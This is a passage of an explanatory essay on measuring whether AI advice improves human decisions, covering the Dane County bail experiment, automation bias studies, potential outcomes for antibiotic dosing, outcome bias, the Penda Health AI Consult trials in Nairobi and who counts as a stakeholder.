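*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* applies D(0) and D(1) to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores and some local considerations into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail.

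*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* compares three ways of deciding. A judge alone makes decision D(0), a judge who sees the algorithm's recommendation makes decision D(1), and a court that left the decision to the algorithm would use the recommendation itself, A. A decision counts as correct if it releases someone who would not then commit misconduct, or sets bail for someone who would if released. The two possible errors are unnecessary bail and a release that ends in misconduct.

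Unnecessary bail is hard to count because when the judge sets bail, nobody learns what the person would have done if released on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can see.

Random assignment gets around part of it. Suppose the court handles 100 arrestees with the recommendation and 100 without it, and chance determines who falls in which group. On average, both groups contain the same number of people who would behave if released. Say that number is 70, though the researchers don't know it. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 60 of the 70 and sets unnecessary bail for 10. With it, she releases 57 and sets unnecessary bail for 13. The researchers can count the 60 and the 57, because those people were free to misbehave and did not. The difference is three, and it would still be three if the unknown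 number were 75. In general:

Extra unnecessary bail with the recommendation = correct releases without it − correct releases with it

This gives the difference between the judge's error rates with and without the recommendation, but neither rate by itself. Comparing the judge with the algorithm alone is harder, because the experiment never let the algorithm decide. If the algorithm recommends release and the judge sets bail, the result of release is unknown. The researchers therefore calculate a range from the worst to the best that the algorithm could have done.

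The experiment covered 1,891 first-arrest cases. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 of them and did not see it in 943.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge released, PSA recommended bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge set bail, PSA recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in 75.5 per cent of the cases in which it was shown and in about 70 per cent of those in which it was hidden. Because showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, the 75.5 per cent doesn't by itself show that the judge usually followed the algorithm. The judge set cash bail in 25.2 per cent of cases without the recommendation and 25.6 per cent with it.

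Showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate for any of the three kinds of misconduct. The algorithm alone would have been harsher than the judge and would have set more unnecessary bail. Which of the two is preferable depends on how bad one considers each error. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge alone if an unnecessary bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Below these thresholds the comparison is inconclusive, and the data did not favour the algorithm alone at any weight that the researchers tried. Given the same information, the language model Llama 3 would also have set more unnecessary bail than the judge, but it is now an old model, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

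The researchers present these results as an illustration of their method, because the data are interim and cover about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. The results also come from only one judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) points out. The judge saw the recommendation only in even-numbered cases.

Raji and Liu also doubt that a judge treats each case separately. In their model, a judge has a default decision and some probability of switching to the algorithm's recommendation when the two differ. That probability may rise as she sees recommendations more often, or fall if she gets too many high-risk warnings to act on or learns that earlier predictions were wrong. A judge who sees the recommendation in only half her cases may give it less attention than one who sees it every time, and the experiment would then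 underestimate the algorithm's effect in everyday use. She may also learn which defendants the algorithm rates as risky and apply the lesson to cases where its recommendation is hidden, so that the algorithm influences even D(0). To limit this carry-over, the Dane County researchers analysed only first arrests, and they cite earlier evidence consistent with independent cases.

### Automation bias

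Researchers studying aviation first described automation bias, which is giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result. A clinician makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error by failing to act because no advice appeared. For example, a doctor makes a commission error if she prescribes the 30 mg an AI recommends although the chart in front of her calls for more.

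To show automation bias, one needs to know D(0), the decision the user would have made without the output, as well as the quality of the advice. If the doctor would have prescribed 30 mg on her own, the output didn't cause her mistake, even though she followed bad advice.

The clearest experimental estimate in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* comes from a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

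The comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without any. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, found that wrong AI advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy significantly below their baseline without advice.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which doctors resisted bad advice much better. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each treated six simulated patients in a mock ward, with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, they stated their doses, saw the AI's recommendation and stated their doses again. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made a third of them unsafe. The doctors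 were also asked whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it. They said yes for 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92 per cent if requests for a senior colleague's opinion count as stopping them.

Several things may explain the contrast with the mammogram study. The unsafe doses were extreme, so they were easier to spot than a wrong category on a mammogram. The doctors had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. The doctors had also committed to a dose before they saw the advice.

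Festor and colleagues also calculated what share of the way toward the advice each doctor moved, which is 0.6 for the doctor who goes from 80 mg to 50 mg. This share did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. The study is too small to show that the shares were equal, but the result is a reason not to rely on refusals alone. If doctors move the same share of the way toward any advice, an extreme recommendation will shift their dose further than a moderate one, even when they would refuse to let a machine give the recommended dose.

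### Unwarranted rejection

The opposite mistake is to give good advice too little weight. It can be harder to detect because the user does what she would have done anyway, so D(1) equals D(0). They are also equal when a user considers the advice properly and has good reason to keep her own plan, or when the advice adds nothing to what she already knew.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that prepares patients' information for specialists. The trial compared the notes of doctors who had PreA's help with the notes of doctors who did not, and a statistical classifier could barely tell them apart. The paper presents this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the AI. But the notes would also be similar if some doctors had ignored useful material, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

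Rejecting a system's advice is not necessarily a mistake, even if the system is good on average. Before their experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues tested their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. They estimated that following its advice would have led to better results overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but this advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. Rejecting the advice for every patient would therefore probably lead to worse results, but rejecting it only for these complicated patients might not. Doctors in the mock ward stopped 29 per cent of safe recommendations, and those decisions may not have been mistakes either, because a safe dose is not always the best one for the patient.

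People can also reject AI advice selectively, in ways that harm particular people. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research on judges who received AI risk scores. When the AI recommended probation for low-risk offenders, the judges declined it disproportionately often for Black defendants, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white defendants. An overall override rate would not have shown this disparity. Ho, the researcher, suggests encouraging judges to pause and reconsider when they deviate from the AI. They would still be free to override it, but the pause would not reduce automation bias, because a judge who accepts a bad recommendation without thinking never deviates from it.

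## The outcome, or what happens afterwards

Mansi and colleagues define "outcome" in two ways. In the main text, an outcome is the situation or consequences that result when users or stakeholders act with an AI output. In the appendix, it is what results from "a human decision or AI output". The penicillin example fits both definitions because a doctor acts on an AI output. Only the appendix definition covers cases where either the output or the person acting on it is missing.

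Some cases have an output but no human action. An automatic insulin pump measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar, calculates a dose and delivers it while she sleeps. Her blood sugar the next morning is an outcome under the appendix's definition but not under the main text's, since nobody acted. The same is true of the worry that keeps a patient awake after he sees "70 per cent chance of sepsis" on a screen. The case is less clear when the system sends an order straight to the pharmacy. No doctor decides anything, but the patient takes the tablets, and the main text counts actions by stakeholders, including patients.

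In other cases, someone makes a decision without an AI output. If the system is down and the doctor prescribes 500 mg twice a day from memory, the patient's recovery is an outcome under the appendix's definition, because it results from a human decision. It is not an outcome under a strict reading of the main text, because nobody acted with an AI output. The appendix's definition is more useful because researchers who compare patients treated with and without AI need the word "outcome" for both groups.

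Whether the decision caused the outcome is a separate question from what the outcome was. Both definitions use the word "results", which suggests a cause, but the pain might have faded without the 50 mg dose. An outcome also needs a measure and a date. "The patient got better" could mean less pain on day three, no pain on day seven or no return visit within a fortnight, and a patient can meet one of these criteria but not another.

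### The outcome that a model predicts

In machine learning, "outcome" often means the variable that a model predicts, which can be quite different from what happens after a decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, separate the two with a hiring example. Y* is 1 if an applicant would be a good worker and 0 if not, and the manager's decision does not change it. Y is what the company gains. If the manager hires the applicant, Y is Y* minus the cost of hiring, and if she does not, Y is 0. With a hiring cost of 0.4, the company gains 0.6 from a good hire and loses 0.4 on a bad one. Even if an algorithm predicted Y* perfectly, Y would still depend on whom the manager hired.

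For a sore throat, Y* could be whether the infection is strep, and Y whether the throat still hurts on day three. A risk score of 70 per cent is a prediction of Y*. Whether the infection is strep is already settled when the doctor decides what to prescribe, but the pain on day three may depend on her decision.

A credit score predicts whether someone will repay a loan, which can happen only if a bank lends the money. So, like the bail algorithm in Dane County, it predicts the outcome of one particular decision, in this case the decision to lend.

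A model trained on past patients can mislead a doctor who overlooks how those patients were treated. Suppose a hospital's doctors have always given antibiotics to patients with the worst sore throats, and few of those patients developed complications. A model trained on the hospital's records may predict a low risk of complications for the next such patient. That prediction is accurate as long as doctors keep prescribing antibiotics to such patients. If a doctor withholds them because the predicted risk is low, the patient's actual risk may be higher. The doctor needs to know the risk both with and without antibiotics, but the model predicts only the risk with them.

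### Y(30), Y(50) and Y(0)

To define an effect, we need an outcome for each possible decision, which statisticians call a potential outcome. In the original penicillin example, let Y be 1 if the patient's pain has lessened by day three and 0 if it has not. Y(50) is then the outcome if the doctor prescribes 50 mg, Y(30) the outcome if she follows the system and prescribes 30 mg, and Y(0) the outcome if she prescribes no penicillin. The zero in Y(0) is a dose, unlike the zero in D(0), the decision the doctor would make without seeing the output. The effect of choosing 50 mg over the system's dose is Y(50) − Y(30), and the effect of choosing it over no drug is Y(50) − Y(0).

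The doctor prescribed 50 mg, so she learns only that Y(50) is 1. She cannot go back and give the same patient 30 mg for the same infection on the same day. Giving him 30 mg the next time he falls ill would not show what it would have done this time, because he would be older and have a different infection. More data about him would not reveal the missing outcomes either, because they never happened. Researchers can estimate average effects by giving different doses to similar groups of patients.

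The following figures are invented. They give the number of patients, out of 100 like this one, whose pain would lessen by day three.

| Dose | Patients with less pain by day three (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| 30 mg | 66 |
| 50 mg | 70 |

On average, prescribing 50 mg relieves 10 more patients in 100 than prescribing nothing, and 4 more than following the system. The benefit of the doctor's decision depends on which alternative it is compared with. If the question is whether she was right to override the system, the benefit is 4 more patients relieved in 100.

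The patient in the example got better, so he is one of the 70. If a larger dose never prevents relief that a smaller dose would have brought, then 60 of the 70 would have felt better without any drug, 6 more would have with 30 mg, and the other 4 would have only with 50 mg. The chance that penicillin made the difference for him is then 10 in 70, or about 14 per cent, and the chance that the override did is 4 in 70, or about 6 per cent.

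These percentages depend on the assumption that a larger dose never does worse. Without it, all 34 patients who would not recover on 30 mg might recover on 50 mg, while 30 of the 66 who would recover on 30 mg might not recover on 50 mg, perhaps because the larger dose makes them vomit. The total recovering on 50 mg would still be 70, as in the table, but 34 of them, or 49 per cent, would not have recovered without the override. Even a perfect trial of the two doses could only place the figure between 6 and 49 per cent, because a trial shows how many patients recover on each dose but not which of them would have recovered on the other.

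The effect of the system is different from the effect of the override. Take the doctor who lowered her planned dose from 80 mg to 50 mg after seeing the system's output of 30 mg. Suppose 72 patients in 100 would feel better on 80 mg, 70 on 50 mg and 66 on 30 mg. Her override raised the patient's chance of feeling better by 4 percentage points compared with following the output, but seeing the output lowered it by 2 points compared with her original plan.

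### How much antibiotics help a sore throat

Cochrane, an international organisation that pools medical trials, compared treatment with no treatment in its review *Antibiotics for adults and children with sore throats* (2021), which covers 29 trials with 15,337 cases. Antibiotics reduced the risk of still having a sore throat by 30 per cent on day three and by 50 per cent at one week. Doctors had to treat just under six patients to prevent one sore throat on day three, and 18 to prevent one at one week.

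These figures imply that about 56 in 100 untreated patients still had a sore throat and the rest had recovered. If treating six patients prevents one sore throat, antibiotics spare about 17 patients in 100, and 17 is 30 per cent of about 56. The same calculation gives about 11 in 100 untreated patients with a sore throat at one week.

| | Sore throat gone without antibiotics | Sore throat gone with antibiotics |
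|---|---|---|
| Day three | About 44 in 100 | About 61 in 100 |
| One week | About 89 in 100 | About 94 in 100 |

Cochrane separately reports that 82 per cent of untreated patients were free of symptoms by one week. This is lower than the 89 per cent in the table, perhaps because some patients whose throats had recovered still had a headache or fever.

If antibiotics slow nobody's recovery, about 17 of the 61 treated patients who have recovered by day three, or just over a quarter, have recovered by then because of the drug. By one week, this is true of between 5 and 6 of the 94 who have recovered, or about 6 per cent. A doctor who waits a week to see whether her prescription worked will therefore see more recoveries than on day three, but a smaller share of them will be due to the drug.

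These figures need caution because most of the trials date from the 1950s, and many of the early ones were done on young men in the US military. Few of the trials separated bacterial infections from viral ones, and antibiotics help more when the cause is strep. The Italian guideline *Treatment of acute pharyngitis in children*, which uses an earlier edition of the review, reports that antibiotics cut the risk of symptoms on day three by 42 per cent in patients with a positive strep swab and by 22 per cent in those with a negative one. The adult in the realistic version of the example has confirmed strep, so the drug probably contributed more to his recovery than to that of the average patient in the trials.

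The choice of outcome also matters. The original example describes "reduced pain", but most trials recorded whether people still had a sore throat, not how much it hurt. Cochrane notes that its review would underestimate the benefit if antibiotics also make the pain milder. *Amoxicillin vs. placebo to reduce symptoms in children* did measure intensity and found no difference between children with strep who took the antibiotic and those who took a placebo, but the trial was too small to settle the point. Measuring pain on day three also leaves out complications. In Cochrane's review, antibiotics cut the odds of quinsy, an abscess beside the tonsil, by 84 per cent, but few patients get one.

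These trials compare antibiotics with placebo or no treatment, so they help estimate Y(500) − Y(0). In the realistic version, the doctor prescribed 500 mg twice a day and the system recommended 250 mg, so the effect of the override is Y(500) − Y(250). To estimate that, researchers would have to compare the two doses.

### When the output reaches the patient another way

The chain A → D → Y assumes that the output reaches the patient only through the doctor's decision. McLaughlin and Spiess call this assumption exclusion. In simplified form, where d is the decision and r the recommendation:

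Y(d, r) = Y(d)

A patient who is prescribed 50 mg must fare the same whether the system recommended 30 mg, 50 mg or nothing.

The assumption fails if a patient sees a lower dose on the doctor's screen and takes only half his tablets. It also fails if a pharmacist sees that the prescription differs from the recommendation and holds the tablets until the next morning while she tries to reach the doctor. In both cases, the doctor's decision is the same as it would have been without the output, but the patient takes less of the drug or starts it later.

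McLaughlin and Spiess point out that exclusion also fails when a recommendation changes how a person carries out a decision, or when the decision has unrecorded aspects, such as effort or timing. Suppose that disagreeing with the system makes the doctor uneasy. She prescribes 50 mg, as she would have anyway, but tells the patient to ring her if he gets worse. He rings, and she catches a complication early. A hospital that logged only doses would conclude that the output had improved the outcome without changing her decision.

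The hospital could deal with this case by recording the advice to ring as part of D, along with the dose. Better records of the doctor's choices would not deal with the patient who halves his tablets, because he changed his own behaviour.

A randomised comparison is still useful when exclusion fails, meaning that the system affects outcomes other than through doctors' decisions. If researchers randomly choose which doctors see the system, the difference in outcomes between the two groups' patients measures the total effect of showing it. But they cannot attribute that whole difference to better or worse decisions.

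### Outcome bias

People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the result, even when the person who made it could not have known what the result would be. Baron and Hershey demonstrated this tendency, called outcome bias, in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), using five experiments in which students judged other people's medical decisions or gambles. In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and lengthen his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Students rated the decision more highly when the operation succeeded than when the man died.

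Across the experiments, a good result also led students to rate the decision-maker as more competent, or to be more willing to let that person decide for them. When Baron and Hershey asked whether outcomes should count in such judgments, the students said no, but their ratings followed the outcomes anyway. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people recruited online and found the bias again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

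Doctors also judge each other's care partly by its outcome. Caplan, Posner and Cheney, in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had been injured. For the same case, some read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

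An outcome can sometimes be evidence about the quality of a decision. If a patient dies, a reviewer who doesn't know what the doctor knew may reasonably suspect that the doctor missed something. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by making clear to the students that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The students could therefore learn nothing new from the man's death about whether an 8 per cent risk was worth taking.

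A decision is sound if it was reasonable given what the doctor knew or could easily have found out. Soundness and outcome can combine in four ways, shown here for the adult with strep for whom the system recommends a children's dose.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | She checks the record and prescribes 500 mg twice a day, and he recovers | She prescribes the same dose after the same check, and he develops quinsy anyway |
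| Unsound decision | She signs for 250 mg twice a day without reading it, and he recovers | She signs for 250 mg without reading it, and he develops quinsy |

Outcome bias does most damage when an unsound decision turns out well or a sound one turns out badly. If the doctor signs without reading and the patient recovers, nobody complains and she comes to believe that signing without reading is safe. She may also face an inquiry and change a good habit because a patient developed quinsy after a sound decision. Whether her decision was sound is a separate question from what philosophers call moral luck, which is whether she can deserve more blame merely because things turned out badly.

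When most patients recover whatever the doctor does, unsound decisions usually turn out well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital treats 1,000 sore throats and that 100 of the treatment decisions are unsound. A week later, 6 per cent of patients whose treatment decision was sound still have a sore throat, compared with 8 per cent of those whose decision was unsound. That makes 54 bad outcomes from sound decisions and 8 from unsound ones. If the hospital reviewed only these 62 cases, it would miss 92 of the 100 unsound decisions, and most of the decisions it reviewed would be sound.

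### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Two large studies in Kenya measured decisions and outcomes separately. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during the visit. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for moderate ones and red for serious ones. A clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can leave their plan unchanged.

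*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. For the rest, the tool still produced and logged its responses but didn't display them.

To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors during the main study period. The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. The physicians' form covered the notes and the treatment plan but not how the patient fared later, so outcome bias could not easily affect their ratings.

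The ratings have other weaknesses. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, and their agreement was only modestly better than chance. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, which may get better ratings even when the treatment is the same. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and Korom and colleagues say the study was too small to detect a difference of this size. About 60 per cent of patients had no follow-up data.

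Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9 per cent) than those who had received only appropriate medication (12.3 per cent). They suggest that the first group may have been content because they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that measured success by how few patients went elsewhere could therefore end up rewarding unnecessary prescriptions.

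Staff reports of safety problems during the study included two deaths. One was a young adult with chest pain. AI Consult had logged several red alerts, but the clinician did not have the tool and could not see them. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels whose clinician did have the tool. It recommended oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, which were not reliably visible at that early stage. The good advice could help these patients only if their clinicians saw it and acted on it. Penda's reviewers thought that both deaths might have been prevented if the clinicians had done so, which is a judgment about what would have happened under a different decision.

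### The later trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial that followed, which was designed to measure what happened to patients. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics saw 9,691 patients, with or without AI Consult. Research assistants telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and lost contact with only about 1 per cent. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

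The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others.

| Patient outcome | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Not feeling better after about a week (Korom and colleagues) | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Unplanned return visit to Penda (Korom and colleagues) | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Treatment failure within 14 days (Agweyu and colleagues) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
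| Death or hospital admission (Agweyu and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.4% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly lower without the tool, but after the researchers accounted for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI Consult, with a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 of the 675 patients saw a clinician without the tool, while at Zimmerman 1,088 of 1,489 saw one with it. If treatment fails more often at some clinics regardless of the clinician, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16.

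Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevents about 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They designed the trial to detect a drop from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

As in the earlier study, the decisions looked better. When a panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a more favourable rating for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan were about 70 per cent higher with AI Consult. But the researchers found no clear difference in specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients got the right antibiotic treatment or whether adults with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started medication. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so prescribing may still have changed. It is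 unclear how much of the improvement was in care and how much was in the notes.

Better decisions can easily have an effect on patients that is too small to detect. Suppose that the tool prevents one treatment error in every 14 visits, as estimated earlier, and that one error in 20 leads to a treatment failure. The one-in-20 figure is invented, but most of Penda's patients have infections or other illnesses that often clear up on their own. Preventing 71 errors in 1,000 visits would then prevent between 3 and 4 failures. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10, and 3 to 4 is well below that but well within the range they consider plausible. For deaths and hospital admissions, the researchers cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to find a modest difference.

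Clinicians also did not always act on the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts, and rated 92 per cent of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent.

The trial's definition of treatment failure mixes outcomes with decisions. It includes death and a return visit with unresolved symptoms, which are outcomes, but also inappropriate prescriptions and missed diagnoses, which are faults in the clinician's decision whether or not they harm the patient. Research assistants looked for failures by asking patients how they had been, so an inappropriate prescription was probably more likely to be found if the patient had stayed ill.

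Patients in the trial never saw the AI Consult screen and did not know whether their clinician had the tool, so they could not have changed their behaviour in direct response to its output. Longer visits might also affect outcomes, since the extra minutes could help a patient understand how to take a medicine even if the prescription is the same. In the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 minutes without it. In the later trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups, so any such effect was probably small.

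A tool with a modest average effect can still have a large effect on a particular patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a child whom a Penda clinician named Njeri referred to a specialist after AI Consult had checked her work. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started the child on medication. Without the tool, Njeri says, "That child would have just gone home." This is her guess at her own D(0), and she is better placed than anyone to make it. She cannot know what would have happened to the child afterwards. Another clinician might have found the illness a week later, or nobody might have found it in time.

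## Stakeholders, the people affected who do not use the system

The patients in the Nairobi trial were stakeholders. They never saw the AI Consult screen, but the researchers judged the tool mainly by how those patients fared. Mansi and colleagues define stakeholders in their main text as everyone affected by the user's decisions and actions, and their appendix adds people whom an output affects directly. The sleeping patient with an automatic insulin pump is a stakeholder only under the appendix's definition, because no user acts on the pump's calculation.

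Read literally, both definitions include the user. A doctor who prescribes a harmful dose may face a complaint or a lawsuit, so her decision affects her as well. The study's catalogue also separates consequences for the user from consequences involving "other stakeholders", which implies that the user is a stakeholder too. In the penicillin example, however, only the patient and the caregivers are called stakeholders.

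### Affected people and people with influence

The best-known definition of "stakeholder" is wider. In *Strategic Management* (1984), the management scholar R. Edward Freeman includes anyone who can affect or is affected by an organisation's pursuit of its objectives. Freeman was advising managers, who need to pay attention to anyone who could help or block their plans, even people the plans don't harm. In the penicillin example, his definition adds the AI creators and the hospital.

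| Person or organisation | Does the prescription affect them? | Can they affect what happens? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes | Yes, by refusing or stopping the drug |
| Caregiver | Yes | Yes, by giving the drug or forgetting it |
| Future patient with a resistant infection | Possibly | No |
| Pharmacist | Slightly | Yes, by querying the dose |
| Hospital | Yes, through costs and complaints | Yes, by choosing the system and setting the rules for overrides |
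| AI creators | Rarely, unless something goes wrong | Yes, through the system's design |

The narrow definition draws attention to the people who live with the result, including future patients, who can do nothing about it. It tends to obscure people who shape the result but have little at stake. The AI creators may never hear of the patient, but the system recommends 30 mg because of how they built it. A hospital that listed only the people affected by a wrong dose could leave out several who might have prevented it.

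Freeman's definition includes all of them, but it doesn't distinguish those who have power from those who bear the harm. A supplier with a sales team and a patient with a sore throat each count as one stakeholder. A hospital could truthfully report that it had consulted stakeholders after talking only to the supplier, an insurer and its own managers.

Lawyers are stakeholders under Freeman's definition but hardly under the narrow one, because a prescription barely affects them. Mansi and Riedl (2024), in *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability*, argue that lawyers influence AI systems at two stages, and Freeman's definition covers both. Before anyone uses a system, lawyers create rules it must meet, such as the FDA's requirement that developers can always describe how an AI device will change over time. After a harm, they represent the people involved and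 interpret the law for them. Mansi and Riedl also class lawyers as AI creators, which stretches the term, because writing a rule for all dosing systems is a different job from building one.

The narrow definition is better for asking who gains or loses from a prescription, as long as someone also asks who shaped the prescription. The people affected matter because the outcome happens to them, because some of them make choices that change it, and because they have claims on the people who decide.

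### One prescription, several outcomes

"Reduced pain" is the patient's outcome. The same 50 mg prescription has other outcomes for other people.

| Person | Possible benefit | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Less pain, sooner | Side effects such as a rash or diarrhoea |
| Caregiver | Fewer days off work | Collecting the drug and making sure the patient takes it |
| Whoever pays | No second visit to pay for | The price of the drug |
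| Future patients | Fewer people catch the infection | Antibiotics work less well |

Y(50) is therefore a list of outcomes, one for each person, and a decision can improve one person's outcome while worsening another's.

The conflict with future patients arises because penicillin kills sensitive bacteria, leaving resistant ones more room to multiply. Group A strep has stayed sensitive to penicillin, but the drug also reaches other bacteria in the patient's mouth and gut, which can become resistant. It is hard to say whether 50 mg is worse in this respect than 30 mg, though comparing 50 mg with no antibiotic is simpler. A larger dose puts more pressure on sensitive bacteria, but a dose too small to clear an infection may let partly resistant ones survive.

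In the earlier invented figures, 70 in 100 patients had less pain by day three on 50 mg, compared with 60 in 100 without the drug. A patient might reasonably want the drug for a 10-point better chance of relief. But if 100 patients take it, only 10 of them get relief by day three that they would not have had otherwise, and all 100 take a drug that may encourage resistance. A doctor who thinks only of her patient and an official who thinks of the whole town could therefore disagree about the prescription even if they accept the same figures.

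The people affected by a single prescription can also have conflicting interests. A father may want an antibiotic so that his daughter can return to school, while she would rather have a sore throat for another day than swallow the medicine. An insurer saves money if the doctor prescribes nothing, unless the patient then comes back. Even one person's interests can conflict. A patient who pays for his own tablets may decide that recovering slightly faster isn't worth the price, and next year he may need an antibiotic that still works.

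A hospital that claims its AI system "improves outcomes" should say whose outcomes it improves. If the AI creators train a system to reduce return visits, they have chosen an outcome that matters to whoever pays for the visits and perhaps matters less to the patient.

### What doctors and teachers wanted to know

Doctors and teachers interviewed by Mansi and colleagues often asked about people who would not use the system themselves. One doctor wanted the cost of each drug displayed beside the system's recommendation, to judge whether patients could afford the treatment and continue it. Another wanted to know whether cost and side effects had factored into the system's choice among alternatives. Others wanted information that would help them understand a patient's needs and priorities, or talk to a spouse, a child or someone with legal authority to make medical decisions for the patient.

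The teachers had similar concerns about students and parents. One said that information about consequences for others added "the human component" to a placement. Two mentioned talking to a caregiver about the decision. Another said that the system's creators would have to correct errors quickly, because a student could spend a semester in the wrong course while the teacher waited.

When told that a system was 95 per cent accurate, one teacher asked what happened to the other 5 per cent and how many of them would know how to correct the mistake. If a district used the system to place 1,000 students, 50 would get a wrong recommendation. The accuracy figure measures the system's outputs across all students, not the outcomes for those 50 or what they could do about the mistake.

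Information about consequences for other stakeholders led to more actions outside the system than any other category of information except ways to get support. Most of these actions involved talking to someone, which fits the idea that users need this information partly because they have to explain a decision to the person it affects.

The researchers interviewed only doctors and teachers, so the interviews can't show whether patients, parents or students would ask for the same things. A doctor may assume that a patient cares most about cost when the patient is more worried about drowsiness at work. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) also interviewed no patients for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*. They spoke to 40 clinicians, AI developers and administrators at one group of English hospitals, and they call for future research to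 include patients' perspectives.

### Choices between the prescription and the outcome

A prescription does nothing until someone takes the drug. The pharmacist can query the dose, and the patient can refuse the tablets, forget some or stop early. D stands for the user's decision, so these later choices need letters of their own. Let P be what the pharmacist dispenses and T what the patient takes:

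A → D → P → T → Y

In the realistic version of the example, the system recommends 250 mg twice a day and the doctor prescribes 500 mg twice a day for ten days. The pharmacist dispenses twenty 500 mg tablets. The patient feels well after four days and stops, having taken eight. Whether his choice to stop is part of the explanation depends on the outcome in question, because it could contribute to a relapse the following week but not to his pain on day three.

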